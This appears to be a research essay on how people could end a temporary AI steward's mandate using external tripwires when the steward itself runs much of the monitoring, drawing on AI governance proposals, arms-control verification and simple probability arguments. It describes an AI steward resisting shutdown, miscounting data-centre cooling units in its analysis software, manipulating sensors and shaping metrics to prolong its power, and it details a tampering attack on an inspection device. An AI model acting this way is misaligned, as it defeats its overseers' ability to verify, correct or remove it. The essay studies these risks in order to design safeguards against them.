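# External tripwires for ending AI stewardship when the AI controls the monitoring

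## A temporary AI steward and the problem of ending its mandate

An AI steward is a hypothetical AI system that people put in charge of protecting civilisation from catastrophe, with the power to watch for dangers and intervene against them. Several writers have proposed a temporary steward, which would hold its powers (its mandate) only while some grave danger lasted. The proposals are much vaguer about how the mandate would end than about how it would begin. The ending could be tied to facts that people can measure for themselves, such as who holds the world's AI chips, what DNA is being synthesised, or how many groups could already build a dangerous technology. But a steward powerful enough to protect civilisation would probably also run many of the instruments used to measure these facts.

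### The danger that would justify a steward

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a well-known argument for extreme protective measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

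His main illustration is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". In reality an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have rid the world of glass and batteries, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other physicists would have rediscovered it. A small fraction of people would have used the weapon, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

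Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital interests are at stake. Finally, human motives vary widely enough that a few people would wreck civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis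 is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A technology can make the world vulnerable in several ways. It might make mass destruction easy, give great powers an incentive to strike first, give millions of people an incentive to do small harms that add up to ruin, or carry a risk of accident that nobody notices until too late. This matters when deciding when to stop protecting the world, because evidence that one of these dangers has gone may be irrelevant to the others.

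Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and finds limited promise in two, restricting technology and changing people's motives. The other two are preventive policing, with surveillance good enough to intercept nearly anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement. He sketches an extreme version of the policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything that seems suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also thinks such a system might have to exist before the danger appears, since there could be only hours or days of warning.

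Bostrom says the hypothesis gives one reason to build these capacities, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He declines to weigh that reason against the obvious dangers of despotism, so he is not recommending that they be built.

Bostrom says little about when the measures should end. He describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In the easy-nukes case, the vulnerability closes when some technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or when civilisation regresses so far that it can no longer make the bombs (though leftover bombs could still be a danger). If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. These conditions describe the end of the danger but don't provide a test that anyone could apply, and Bostrom gives no date, measurement or procedure for taking the surveillance down. He quotes another writer, Sanchez, who warns that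 an architecture of surveillance would be hard to dismantle once established.

Bostrom also argues for a *general* capacity to deal with black balls, including ones that nobody has drawn yet, which makes a temporary mandate awkward. As long as invention continues, somebody can always say that the next ball might be black, so there is still a case for protection after any one vulnerability is closed. A mandate that is supposed to end therefore needs to address a narrower danger than Bostrom's, such as one particular technology or one unstable period.

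### Proposals for a temporary guardian

In Bostrom's sketch, states do the policing and AI is one of their tools. Eight years earlier the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had suggested putting an AI in charge. His AI Nanny would be smarter than people, but at most by as much as people are smarter than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars.

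Goertzel wanted to build the limits into the Nanny's goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block technologies that threatened its ability to do its job. It would stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its instructions, although Goertzel admits that it might misread that instruction too.

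Five premises carry the argument:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology worldwide and to head off disasters.
4. Building an AI Nanny is significantly easier than building a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity (the point at which machines far smarter than people transform the world).
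5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel regards the first four as likely. The fifth, a value judgement, makes the Nanny temporary. The fourth has drawn the most damaging objection. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny would give its builders much less extra time than it seems to, since they would need most of the answers before they could switch it on.

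The Nanny's goals also require it to end its tenure "within 200 years" by handing the world over to an AI more intelligent than itself. Control therefore goes to another machine rather than back to humans, which fits poorly with Goertzel's picture of a nanny who leaves when the children have grown up. The period also has nothing to do with the danger; Goertzel calls 200 "a somewhat arbitrary number", which he put in for convenience of discussion.

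Goertzel is frank about the consequences. If somebody notices a fatal flaw soon after launch, when nobody can undo it, his whole answer is "Oops." If people work out how to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, they wait another 180, and he recommends patience. The word "within" would seem to allow an earlier exit, but he assumes the full term. If the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, perhaps people launch the Nanny again, possibly with "a different, more sophisticated condition for ceding control".

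Goertzel does not specify that more sophisticated condition. The abstract of his journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever, or one that delays it until humanity better understands how to carry it out well. The LessWrong entry adds the option of a delay that lasts until "predetermined conditions are met", without listing any. Because the Nanny would control the world's surveillance and much of its machinery, it would be the natural candidate to decide when humanity understood enough.

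*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a more recent proposal, describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a narrower role. Its main task is to keep the peace during the chaotic period when the first such systems appear. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism with as little surveillance as possible. It would also prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might overpower it, and it would keep improving itself. Like the Nanny, it could outlast its usefulness, but this proposal does provide an exit by letting a consensus of the world's major powers amend its duties or retire it.

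The proposal doesn't specify the conditions for that consensus, beyond the sensible point that they shouldn't name today's powers. The night watchman would also block every attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed before launch. The people writing the exit clause therefore have to get it right the first time, because if it proves unworkable, the steward is required to resist improvised alternatives.

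*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks what minimal amount of intervention would keep the world stable. It notes that, after a successful American national project to build advanced AI, people could leave this question to future superintelligent systems. For a steward's mandate, this would mean asking the steward how much stewardship the world still needs.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

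Daniel Kokotajlo's draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026) makes a distinction that helps clarify what people give up when they install a steward. Trust-handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could do you serious harm if they chose to, so that you are relying on them not to. Decision-handoff means letting AI systems make the decisions, formally or just in practice.

People already hand off trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer hands off trust by using an AI coding tool that could plant security holes without anyone noticing, and hands off decisions by accepting the tool's choices about how to organise the software unless they look obviously insane. Kokotajlo is concerned with the large versions, in which AI systems could plausibly take over the world if they tried, or are already steering society's most important choices.

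Decision-handoff can happen while people keep formal authority. Kokotajlo compares it to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but studying the Vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war. In principle, people could hand off decisions without handing off trust if other AI systems and human monitors watched the AI closely enough that a takeover attempt would fail, though Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine. Appointing an AI steward would normally involve both kinds of handoff, since the steward has the means to overpower people and decides which threats to act on.

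Kokotajlo argues that people might agree to a temporary AI steward because the alternatives might look worse, for instance if an arms race towards superintelligence is close to setting off a world war. Rival states that don't trust each other might also trust a suitably trained AI to enforce an agreement. But he expects powerful actors to hand off trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

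Commenters on the draft found the terms imprecise. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody would say the shareholders had handed off trust. That commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how well designed the checks are. The criticism seems fair, and this approach is probably more useful for thinking about how to end a mandate, because people can design and inspect checks.

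Another commenter suggested a further category, "epistemic handoff". If a president makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by an AI, that starts to look like decision-handoff in disguise. The same would be true of a human council that had full legal power to dismiss a steward but got everything it knew about the world from that steward.

### Why the steward can't simply report that the danger is over

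The problem of ending the mandate can now be put in steps.

1. A danger justifies the mandate.
2. So the mandate should end when the danger does.
3. Someone has to judge whether the danger has passed, and the steward is better placed to judge than anyone else.
4. If the steward reports that the danger has passed, it loses its power.
5. Even a steward that doesn't care about power could be wrong, and the people relying on it might have no way to tell.

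The mandate might continue after the danger has passed (a missed ending) or end while the danger persists (a premature ending). A steward that wrongly declared the world safe could do at least as much damage as one that stayed too long, although fear of an AI that clings to power draws attention to missed endings.

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) supports the third step. Rost examines a superintelligence with a limited, revocable role in government. Legislatures can delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor what those bodies do, judge the results and take the power back. With a far more capable agent, Rost argues, this relationship could reverse, because the agent understands its overseers much better than they understand it. The agent may be the only party able to tell whether a metric still tracks what people care about.

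Goertzel would dispute the fourth step. He regards the saying that power corrupts as a claim about human psychology, and sees no reason why a machine built to pursue fixed goals should turn greedy. He may be right, but the fourth step doesn't depend on greed. Even a steward that sincerely wanted only to prevent catastrophe would have a reason to stay whenever there was doubt, and there will always be some doubt. Leaving too early could be disastrous, while staying too long would seem to it to do little harm unless its designers gave weight to human self-government. Rost adds that even ordinary independent institutions tend to expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended. Most of the failures he identifies would persist even if the AI were trying to carry out its assigned task.

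An honest steward might hand power back unprompted. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post that builds on Kokotajlo's distinction, says this is likely enough that people should keep their own decision-making institutions running. But each reason it gives for handing back depends on the AIs' own assessment, such as that they have achieved their minimal goals or that the handoff was a mistake.

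External tripwires are meant to take this assessment away from the steward. People would decide in advance what quantity to measure, what threshold to set, and what happens when the quantity crosses it. In AI policy, "tripwire" usually means something else. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for an AI capability dangerous enough to trigger strong safeguards. A tripwire on a steward's mandate would instead suspend or remove powers that the steward already holds.

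An external tripwire is attractive because nobody would need to follow the steward's reasoning. Legislators who couldn't run a central bank can still see whether inflation is on target, and can replace the bank's leaders if it isn't. If some publicly observable number indicated the danger as well as the inflation rate indicates how monetary policy is doing, people could use it to decide when to end the mandate. Rost gives a reason to doubt that this would work for an AI steward. A sufficiently capable agent could anticipate and shape the metrics by which people judge it. A steward with Goertzel's surveillance network and robots could do this by manipulating the sensors, choosing which data people see, or changing the world that the sensors measure.

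Very little has been written on whether any external tripwire could work when the AI controls the monitoring. Rost finds no established literature that directly addresses even the broader idea of a bounded governing role for a superintelligence. No AI steward exists to experiment on, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from mathematical work on agents that can tamper with their sensors, human institutions in which the monitored party controlled the monitoring, and the behaviour of existing AI systems.

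## What a termination tripwire is and when an observation is independent

A termination tripwire has three parts: an indicator (the quantity people measure), a threshold and a consequence. The consequence might end the steward's mandate, or only remove some of the steward's powers until people decide otherwise.

Suppose a steward's job is to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous AI. Under a tripwire, the steward might lose its authority to shut down data centres if inspectors find fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents of unregistered computing power worldwide in each of three successive years. (The numbers are invented, and an H100-equivalent is the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) The flaw in this example is that inspectors will also find few chips if they don't look very hard.

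A tripwire needs a threshold because otherwise somebody can always argue that the number should fall a little further before it's safe to end the stewardship. It also needs a consequence, or crossing the threshold will inform people without committing anyone to act. People need to fix these terms in advance because they may later get much of their information from the steward. Even a complete tripwire needs a separate default rule for what happens if no trustworthy reading arrives.

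An expiry date, such as Goertzel's 200 years, is not a tripwire in this sense. Its advantage is that a steward can't do much about the calendar, but the calendar contains no information about the danger. A periodic review isn't a tripwire either, because it sets when people will decide but not what evidence would oblige them to end the mandate. The night watchman's exit clause, which lets a consensus of major powers retire the watchman, is closer to a review because it has a procedure but no indicator.

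A tripwire has no force unless people have an off switch, or something like it, to carry out the consequence. But they can have a switch without knowing when to press it.

A false alarm from a termination tripwire also does more harm than one from the usual tripwires of AI policy, because the world loses its protection. With the usual tripwires, a company only wastes some effort on safeguards.

### Tripwires on the danger and tripwires on the steward

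Some tripwires would fire because the danger is over, and others because the steward has overstepped, for example by acquiring more computing power than its mandate allows or by entering systems it isn't authorized to enter. One confirmed breach is enough to show that a steward has overstepped, but showing that a danger is over requires evidence from everywhere the danger could remain undetected.

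When a tripwire for overstepping fires, the danger that justified the steward may be as bad as ever, so ending the whole mandate could be a mistake even if the steward deserves it. It would often make more sense to suspend only the powers that the steward abused.

They can also use indicators that require very little observation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state might refuse to cooperate with inspectors. An agreement could treat the refusal as a violation in itself and presume that it conceals a worse one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A steward's mandate could likewise make the tripwire fire if the steward turned inspectors away from a site, even if they never found out what was inside.

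### Ending too late and ending too early

A tripwire on the danger can fail to end AI stewardship when it should, or it can end it too early. The harm from a missed ending usually builds more slowly than the harm from a premature one. People lose self-government year after year, but they might still correct the mistake. A premature ending could lead to a catastrophe that nobody can correct.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a concrete reason to expect this with AI. If restrictions lapse and somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, its owners may never be able to prove that they have deleted every copy, even if they have. The files of today's leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett therefore considers developing such a model almost impossible to reverse.

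A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the danger persists, C the harm from ending the mandate while it does, and M the harm from keeping an unnecessary steward for one more year. Ending now beats waiting a year if p × C is less than (1 − p) × M, or in other words if

p < M / (M + C).

If people think ending the mandate too early would be 99 times as bad as a needless year of stewardship, they should end it only when the chance that the danger persists is below 1 per cent.

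A steward that wanted to stay would only have to keep people's doubts above 1 per cent. This is much easier than persuading them that the danger is still there, particularly if the steward runs some of the instruments. Similarly, Barnett notes that if governments think it likely enough that somebody has subverted the monitoring of AI chips, their suspicion could effectively undermine the monitoring, even if nobody has tampered with it.

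However, the calculation treats each extra year as equally harmful, but people who live under a steward for decades could lose the skills and institutions they would need to manage without it. Eventually they might be unable to end the mandate at all, and a missed ending would then be as permanent as many catastrophes. Avoiding a premature ending therefore shouldn't always take priority.

### How treaty writers have handled endings

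Hardly anyone has written about how to end an AI steward's mandate, but a few people have considered how to end an international agreement that limits AI. The most detailed treatment is Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The paper assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI. They would then raise the cap in steps. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and a condition that ends the agreement a termination condition. Nobody in this scenario can switch off a rival's AI programme, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

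To see what earlier negotiators did, Finke surveyed eight treaty regimes:

- the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the same two countries
- the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons
- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922
- the Biological Weapons Convention
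- the Paris Agreement on climate change
- the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

None of them names specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly have rules for a state that wants to leave before the goal has been reached. START ran for 15 years, with a possible five-year extension, and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty had no time limit but included a similar withdrawal clause, which the United States used to leave in 2002. North Korea announced its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still don't accept that it has left.

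The ozone treaties are the most informative case. Scientists can measure the ozone layer directly, so the negotiators could easily have named a level of recovery at which the restrictions would lapse. They didn't, perhaps because states could leave the treaties and so didn't need an objective end to them. People living under a steward probably couldn't leave individually, because a steward that protected only the people who consented wouldn't protect anyone from a pandemic.

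Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition captures whether people have dealt with the risks, even when someone tries to game it. AI companies would work to satisfy the condition whatever its purpose, and other actors might try to prolong the restrictions after they stopped being useful. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, using evidence that all signatories trust. Preservation of sovereignty means a state has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. Precedent means a similar condition has worked in earlier agreements.

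The resulting grades are as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Expiry after a set period | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by a state citing exceptional events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
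| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the condition to be specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

These are one author's qualitative judgements, and the table and the text don't match in one place (the text calls the precedent for having no condition low). But the general pattern is believable. The condition that tracks the danger best, progress in preparedness, is harder to verify than a calendar date. "Preparedness" here covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, and neither has an obvious unit of measurement.

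In one of the paper's examples, people did find a unit. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system built to resist attempts to extract harmful output, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. A tripwire with that threshold would have fired. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

When the desiderata conflict, Finke would put accuracy first, then sovereignty, then verifiability, then precedent. This order assumes that governments see AI as roughly as dangerous as nuclear war looked in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from AI. For a steward, verifiability should probably rank higher, because an accurate condition isn't much use if only the party that would lose power can check it.

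The paper ends by recommending a two-stage agreement. The first stage lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties can't agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state can withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

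The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up, and wants the signatories to have time to stay ahead. Four months would be a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier survey.

So the most careful proposal available postpones the main question. It follows the ozone regime, in which states first signed a convention that committed them largely to research, then agreed on binding limits two years later. Postponement seems reasonable for governments that can meet again in five years with their own advisers and intelligence services. It would be much riskier with a steward, because by the time people wrote the ending condition, they might be relying on the steward to tell them what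 was feasible.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go a bit further in naming conditions. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Conditions for lifting it might include:

- an AI alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems
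- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentration of power and so on. The details, they say, are open to debate.

The agreement is much more exact about its restrictions. It bans training an AI with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), requires approval for anything above 10^22, and bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. None of the conditions for lifting the agreement has a number attached. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that warns against building superintelligence, has the same gap. Its page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers no, and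 proposes using the time to make human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology. They would have to be smart enough never to expect a project to finish on time and under budget unless it really would, but that is not a measurable threshold.

All these proposals are for agreements that humans run. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to check on each other, so if one government fakes its data, the other has its own spies and satellites and a reason to use them. A steward might have no such rival, especially if, like the night watchman, it had orders to prevent one.

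### From an event to a human decision

For a tripwire to work, something that happens in the world has to lead to a decision by people. There are several links in between:

1. Event: somebody fills a building with AI chips.
2. Sensor: a camera, meter or other instrument registers some trace of it.
3. Transmission: the reading travels to wherever people store and use it.
4. Processing: software or a person turns the reading into a number.
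5. Interpretation: someone works out what the number implies about the danger.
6. Decision: people with the authority to act compare the result with the threshold, and do something.

An observation is independent if the steward controls none of these links. A protected sensor, one whose readings the steward is known to be unable to alter, secures only the second link. Its readings could still pass through a network the steward runs or end up in a briefing the steward wrote.

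An objective number is not necessarily an independent observation. A number is objective, roughly, if anyone who applies the same rules to the same inputs gets the same answer. Electricity consumption in kilowatt-hours is objective in this sense, but an electricity company would still be unwise to let its customers build their own meters and send in the readings. Objectivity rules out disagreement about how to calculate, but it doesn't establish where the inputs came from or who wrote the program that did the calculating.

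Multiple sources aren't necessarily independent. If six instruments feed into one program, a fault in that program can affect all six readings.

### A satellite image of a data centre

A tripwire might depend on how much computing power a certain data centre contains. A private company takes a genuine photograph of the centre from its own satellite. The steward never touches the camera, but it wrote the software that analyses the picture.

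A working version of this analysis, without the steward, appears in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centres for its public database. Epoch AI buys images from vendors such as Vantor and Airbus. AI chips give off so much heat that most data centres have large cooling units outside or on the roof, and a sharp enough image shows how many there are and how many fans each one has. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which converts these features into cooling capacity. It then calculates

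IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

and, after working out which chips the site probably uses,

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

The overheads allow for other equipment that uses power or gives off heat. A last conversion turns the chips into H100-equivalents.

The steward's software could follow all of these formulas and still overlook a third of the cooling units at a few chosen sites. Anyone who ran the program on the same image would get the same wrong answer, so the number would be objective, but repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal the error. The observation would fail the independence test at the processing link, even though the event, the sensor and the transmission were all in order.

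People can check this link by hand. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow stated in a permit document works out to almost exactly the same figure. If people recounted the fans in a random sample of images, and the steward didn't know which ones, the steward would run a considerable risk of being caught if it miscounted.

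Mistakes in interpretation are harder to catch. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got a figure of 1.5 gigawatts. That was unrealistic for a building of that size, which gave the analysts reason to be suspicious. A deliberate error would presumably be smaller and could go unnoticed within the method's ordinary uncertainty.

The satellite image doesn't show the type of chip, so Epoch AI usually infers it from separate estimates of which companies own which chips. Somebody who falsified those estimates could change the final number without altering the image. The strongest protection is evidence that reaches people by different routes. Epoch AI had six sources on the power capacity of a large site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports and its own models, and they gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. This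 agreement is reassuring because no single party could have arranged it, but it would mean very little if the steward had compiled all six.

People could plausibly hand this work to an AI. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to search for permits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six AI models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for employees. But a steward capable of protecting civilisation would be faster and cheaper than the analysts, and for most purposes probably better. People would have to keep paying for the inferior human analysis just because the steward hadn't produced it.

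### Watching from outside

Arms control negotiators have dealt with a version of this problem for over fifty years. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts that the two sides agreed to verify compliance using their own assets, chiefly spy satellites, without on-site inspections. These assets were politely called "national technical means".

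Each country owned the sensor, transmission, processing and interpretation in its monitoring chain, and the other side controlled only the event. To protect this arrangement, both sides promised in the interim agreement (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021) not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment to impede them. The concealment ban didn't require either side to change its current construction practices, so a factory that already had a roof could keep it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes matching obligations in the ABM Treaty.

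Satellites and other remote methods can work surprisingly well. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing data under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The United States still judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this assessment came from national technical means rather than inspectors.

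New START expired in February 2026, and the European Leadership Network points out that the legal ban on interfering with the other side's satellites expired with it. The Federation's proposal for a replacement, *Inspections Without Inspectors*, would restore that ban and have each country expose its weapons to the other's satellites, for example by opening missile silos as a satellite passes over. A country could also display the re-entry vehicles that carry its warheads. The satellite couldn't show whether these were real or decoys, but counting them would still give an upper limit on the number of real ones. The proposal also includes using AI to help count bombers in images, which would be fine as long as the country relying on the count had its own AI.

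Watching from outside has limits. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* explains that states often can't share what they learn without revealing their sources and methods, and that their own sensors can't collect information about warheads inside sensitive facilities. Someone has to bring an instrument into the building to collect that information.

### Trusting a device that the host has handled

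The country that owns the warheads (the host) won't let an inspector's instrument near them unless it is sure the instrument can't leak the design. So the host has to examine the instrument first, and might tamper with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a tension between certification, which gives the host confidence that the equipment is safe and won't reveal secrets, and authentication, which gives the inspector confidence that it works properly and hasn't been tampered with.

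Under New START, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining the equipment and partly take it apart with an inspector present. Between inspections, it stayed in a building the host controlled. This was tolerable because the equipment did little more than count neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were *not* nuclear, and inspectors checked it by seeing whether it responded to a known radioactive source.

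A device that confirmed real warheads would give the host far more reason to cheat. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a determined state could get past most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. They built a detector and then attacked it. In one attack, malicious code duplicated about 10 per cent of the gamma-ray detections, but only when the device's clock showed that an inspection was under way. The host could then remove 10 per cent of the material from each weapon and still pass. The attackers had altered a software library that the main analysis program used, so checking only the program would have revealed nothing.

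Their defence is to run the device on a secret random sequence of settings before the host gets it, then repeat the sequence after the host returns it. If the outputs differ by more than the natural randomness of radioactive decay would explain, someone has probably tampered with it. This caught both attacks they tried. But the inspector must have had the device in a known good state, and must get it back before the host can undo the tampering.

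Another approach is to put an "information barrier" between the detector and the people using it, so that they see only a pass or a fail. Both sides then have to trust the barrier. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that after thirty years of research nobody had produced a barrier that satisfied both host and inspector. They built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor was designed in the 1970s and has only about 4,200 transistors. It's hard to hide much in so simple a chip, and it's implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in it to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet thought of.

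Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, build an information barrier without a computer. They observe that an information barrier moves the problem from checking the warhead to checking the barrier, and that modern chips have millions of components too small to inspect by X-ray. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary, centimetre-scale electrical parts, which people can X-ray or cut open. It counts neutrons within agreed windows of time and shows the total on a row of lights. In tests it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

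Even this doesn't secure the whole chain. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could swap a component during manufacture or shipping, and they haven't yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply and its cables. This is the state of the art for one measurement of one object, when both governments can hire as many engineers as they like.

A well-chosen question can make verification easier. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* describes a radio-wave system that checks whether items in a storage room have moved. It can detect changes of a few millimetres and needs neither tamper-resistant sensors nor secure communication channels at the site, but it can show little more than whether the room has changed.

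Researchers on AI agreements face the same difficulties. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a rival uses its AI chips, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers. Several depend on devices that both sides have vetted. National intelligence is the only one that a state might be able to carry out alone, but they consider its effectiveness unclear and treat satellite images as only a supplement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest rerunning some of a rival's computations in a data centre that everyone trusts, which they admit is "a tall order". As a last resort, Barnett suggests that states could turn off their AI chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would be expensive, but the inspectors would not have to trust any of the host's software.

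In all of this work, the inspector keeps the secret test sequence, the reference designs and the spare parts in a laboratory that the host has never entered. After some years of stewardship, people might not have such a laboratory, because the steward could have designed their instruments, run the factories that made the parts and maintained the networks. Kütt and Glaser's reasoning about old chips suggests a partial remedy. People could set aside equipment built before the steward existed and keep the steward away from it for as long as the mandate lasts.

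## Why a quiet world does not show that the danger has passed

Suppose the steward is honest, the sensors are perfect, and every reading reaches people unaltered. Ten years without a catastrophe still would not show that the danger has passed, because people should also expect ten quiet years if the danger is as bad as ever and the steward is good at its job.

### A quiet decade in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how little people would learn from a quiet world. How much they learn depends on how likely the quiet would be if the danger persisted, compared with if it had passed.

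Say people start with a 50 per cent probability that the danger persists. If it does and there is no guard, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent a year. The guard stops 99 per cent of catastrophes, which cuts the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent. If the danger has gone, there will be no catastrophe with or without a guard. (These numbers are invented too.) After n quiet years, the probability that the danger persists is

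(1 − r)^n / ((1 − r)^n + 1)

where r is the yearly chance of catastrophe if the danger persists.

Without the guard, r is 0.1. A dangerous world would get through ten years unharmed about 35 per cent of the time, so ten quiet years lower the probability of danger from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent. With the guard, r is 0.001. A dangerous world would then get through ten years unharmed 99 per cent of the time, so ten quiet years lower the probability only to about 49.7 per cent.

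Waiting longer doesn't help much. If people won't end the mandate until the probability of danger is below 1 per cent, they need about 44 quiet years if there is no guard, or about 4,600 if there is one.

The better the guard, the less people learn from a quiet period about whether the danger has passed, and with a perfect guard they learn nothing. They learn more if they doubt the guard. If they think there's an even chance that it does nothing, ten quiet years lower the probability of danger to about 40 per cent, because a useless guard would probably have let something through by then.

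One remedy is to count the attempts that the guard stopped, but this works only if the guard doesn't discourage people from trying. Suppose every catastrophe in the example starts with somebody's attempt to cause one. If the guard deters nobody, ten years without an attempt lower the probability of danger to 26 per cent, just as if there had been no guard. But if nine in ten would-be attackers give up because they expect to be caught, usually leaving no record, attempts come at a rate of only 1 per cent a year, and ten years without one lower the probability only to 47 per cent.

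### Preclearance and the umbrella

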